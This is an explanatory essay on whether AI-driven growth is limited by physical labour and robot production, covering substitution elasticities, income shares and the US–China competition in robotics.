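Planning permission and safety rules could delay all of this. Binder replies that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move next door, and that some country would always be tempted to allow them. This argument is much stronger for factories, whose products can be shipped, than for homes, hospitals and restaurants, which have to be near the people who use them. For example, making more robots abroad won't give a city more flats if the city doesn't let robots build them.

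The objection about dexterity concerns Binder's starting assumption of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that AGI could also operate robots, because remote work already includes tasks that demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. The best language models can do much expert remote work, but they couldn't get a single item of laundry into a washing machine when controlling a simulated humanoid. If Binder answers that these models are not yet AGI, then his yearly doubling begins only when AI can do every kind of work in factories and on building sites, which may be years after it can write software better than anyone.

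The dexterity objection is less damaging than it sounds. Engineers can redesign a production line so that simple grippers can handle every part, so factories don't need robots that can fold shirts. People can also do some of the tasks that robots can't. Binder points out that if robots could do 19 tasks out of 20, moving the whole workforce to the remaining one would let production grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes that displaced workers can learn that task. Training enough of them would take a while if the task were repairing the machines that cut precision gears.

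### What forecasters should expect to wait for

AI agents can write software, prove theorems, give legal advice, run a company's accounts or break into its computers without new bodies. Forecasts of these effects can follow the pace of AI progress, though customers and courts may take longer to adapt. Cheaper homes, better care for elderly people and more electricity depend on physical work, and should come later unless robots improve very quickly. Many forecasts mix these two kinds of effect. An AI system may design a new battery in a week, but a factory has to make it before anyone can drive further on one charge.

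The number of agents also depends on physical work, because agents run on chips, and people have to build the chip factories, datacentres and power stations. Anyone who forecasts billions of agents is therefore also assuming a large amount of construction.

Some people in robotics expect the delay to be short. Eric Jang, who then led AI work at the humanoid maker 1X, argued in 2024 that general intelligence with and without a robot body would arrive at roughly the same time, because the engineering problems are so similar. Even if he is right about ability, robots would still be scarce. Denain and Rivière's surge starts with robots that already work, and production still takes three years to reach a few million a year.

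Forecasters can also look for evidence of which elasticity is correct. If thinking is a poor substitute for physical work, prices for building, repairs and care should rise relative to prices for anything an agent can do alone. If it is a good substitute, we should see people choosing remote services, such as online lessons or medical appointments, even where in-person ones are still available.

### Who gains if robots are scarce?

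Under this production function, physical work would start with half of all income if each input earned what it added to output. After a hundredfold rise in cognitive work, physical work's share would be 99% at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 9% at an elasticity of 2. Physical work would still earn more in total at the higher elasticity, because 9% of an economy that has grown 30-fold is more than 99% of one that has doubled.

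This income goes to whoever supplies the physical work, such as plumbers or the owners of robots. Kording and Marinescu find that, with a fixed amount of AI, wages first rise as automation spreads and then fall, because people who lose desk jobs compete for physical ones. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. More physical capital helps workers in their model, since a crowded building site is less of a problem when there are more cranes. Robots in the model can't take over physical jobs at anything near the speed of AI, so it describes only the period when physical labour is scarce.

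China has the most obvious advantage of any country. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world's total. IDC attributes about 78% of humanoid shipments in early 2026 to China, and the Chinese industry body says 97%. *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the lead down to cheap hardware, a deep supply chain and heavy state support. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the government's plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to the country's industrial system.

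The United States is stronger than China in AI software. The German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World* reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's. It argues that whichever country can combine good models with large-scale manufacturing will gain a lasting industrial and military advantage. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

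If models are easy to copy or buy and factories are not, a country that is a few months behind in AI could put slightly worse models into far more robots. This seems less likely if the best models are much better at designing robots and running factories, or if the country that has them refuses to share them. China currently leads in humanoid robots, but most of them don't do useful work yet, so its engineers, suppliers and ability to build a factory in under a year are probably worth more than the robots.

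A head start could matter a great deal once growth was under way. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, including production of weapons. He also worries that citizens could lose influence over their governments. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some hold over them, but a state whose robots did both the work and the fighting would no longer depend on its citizens in these ways.
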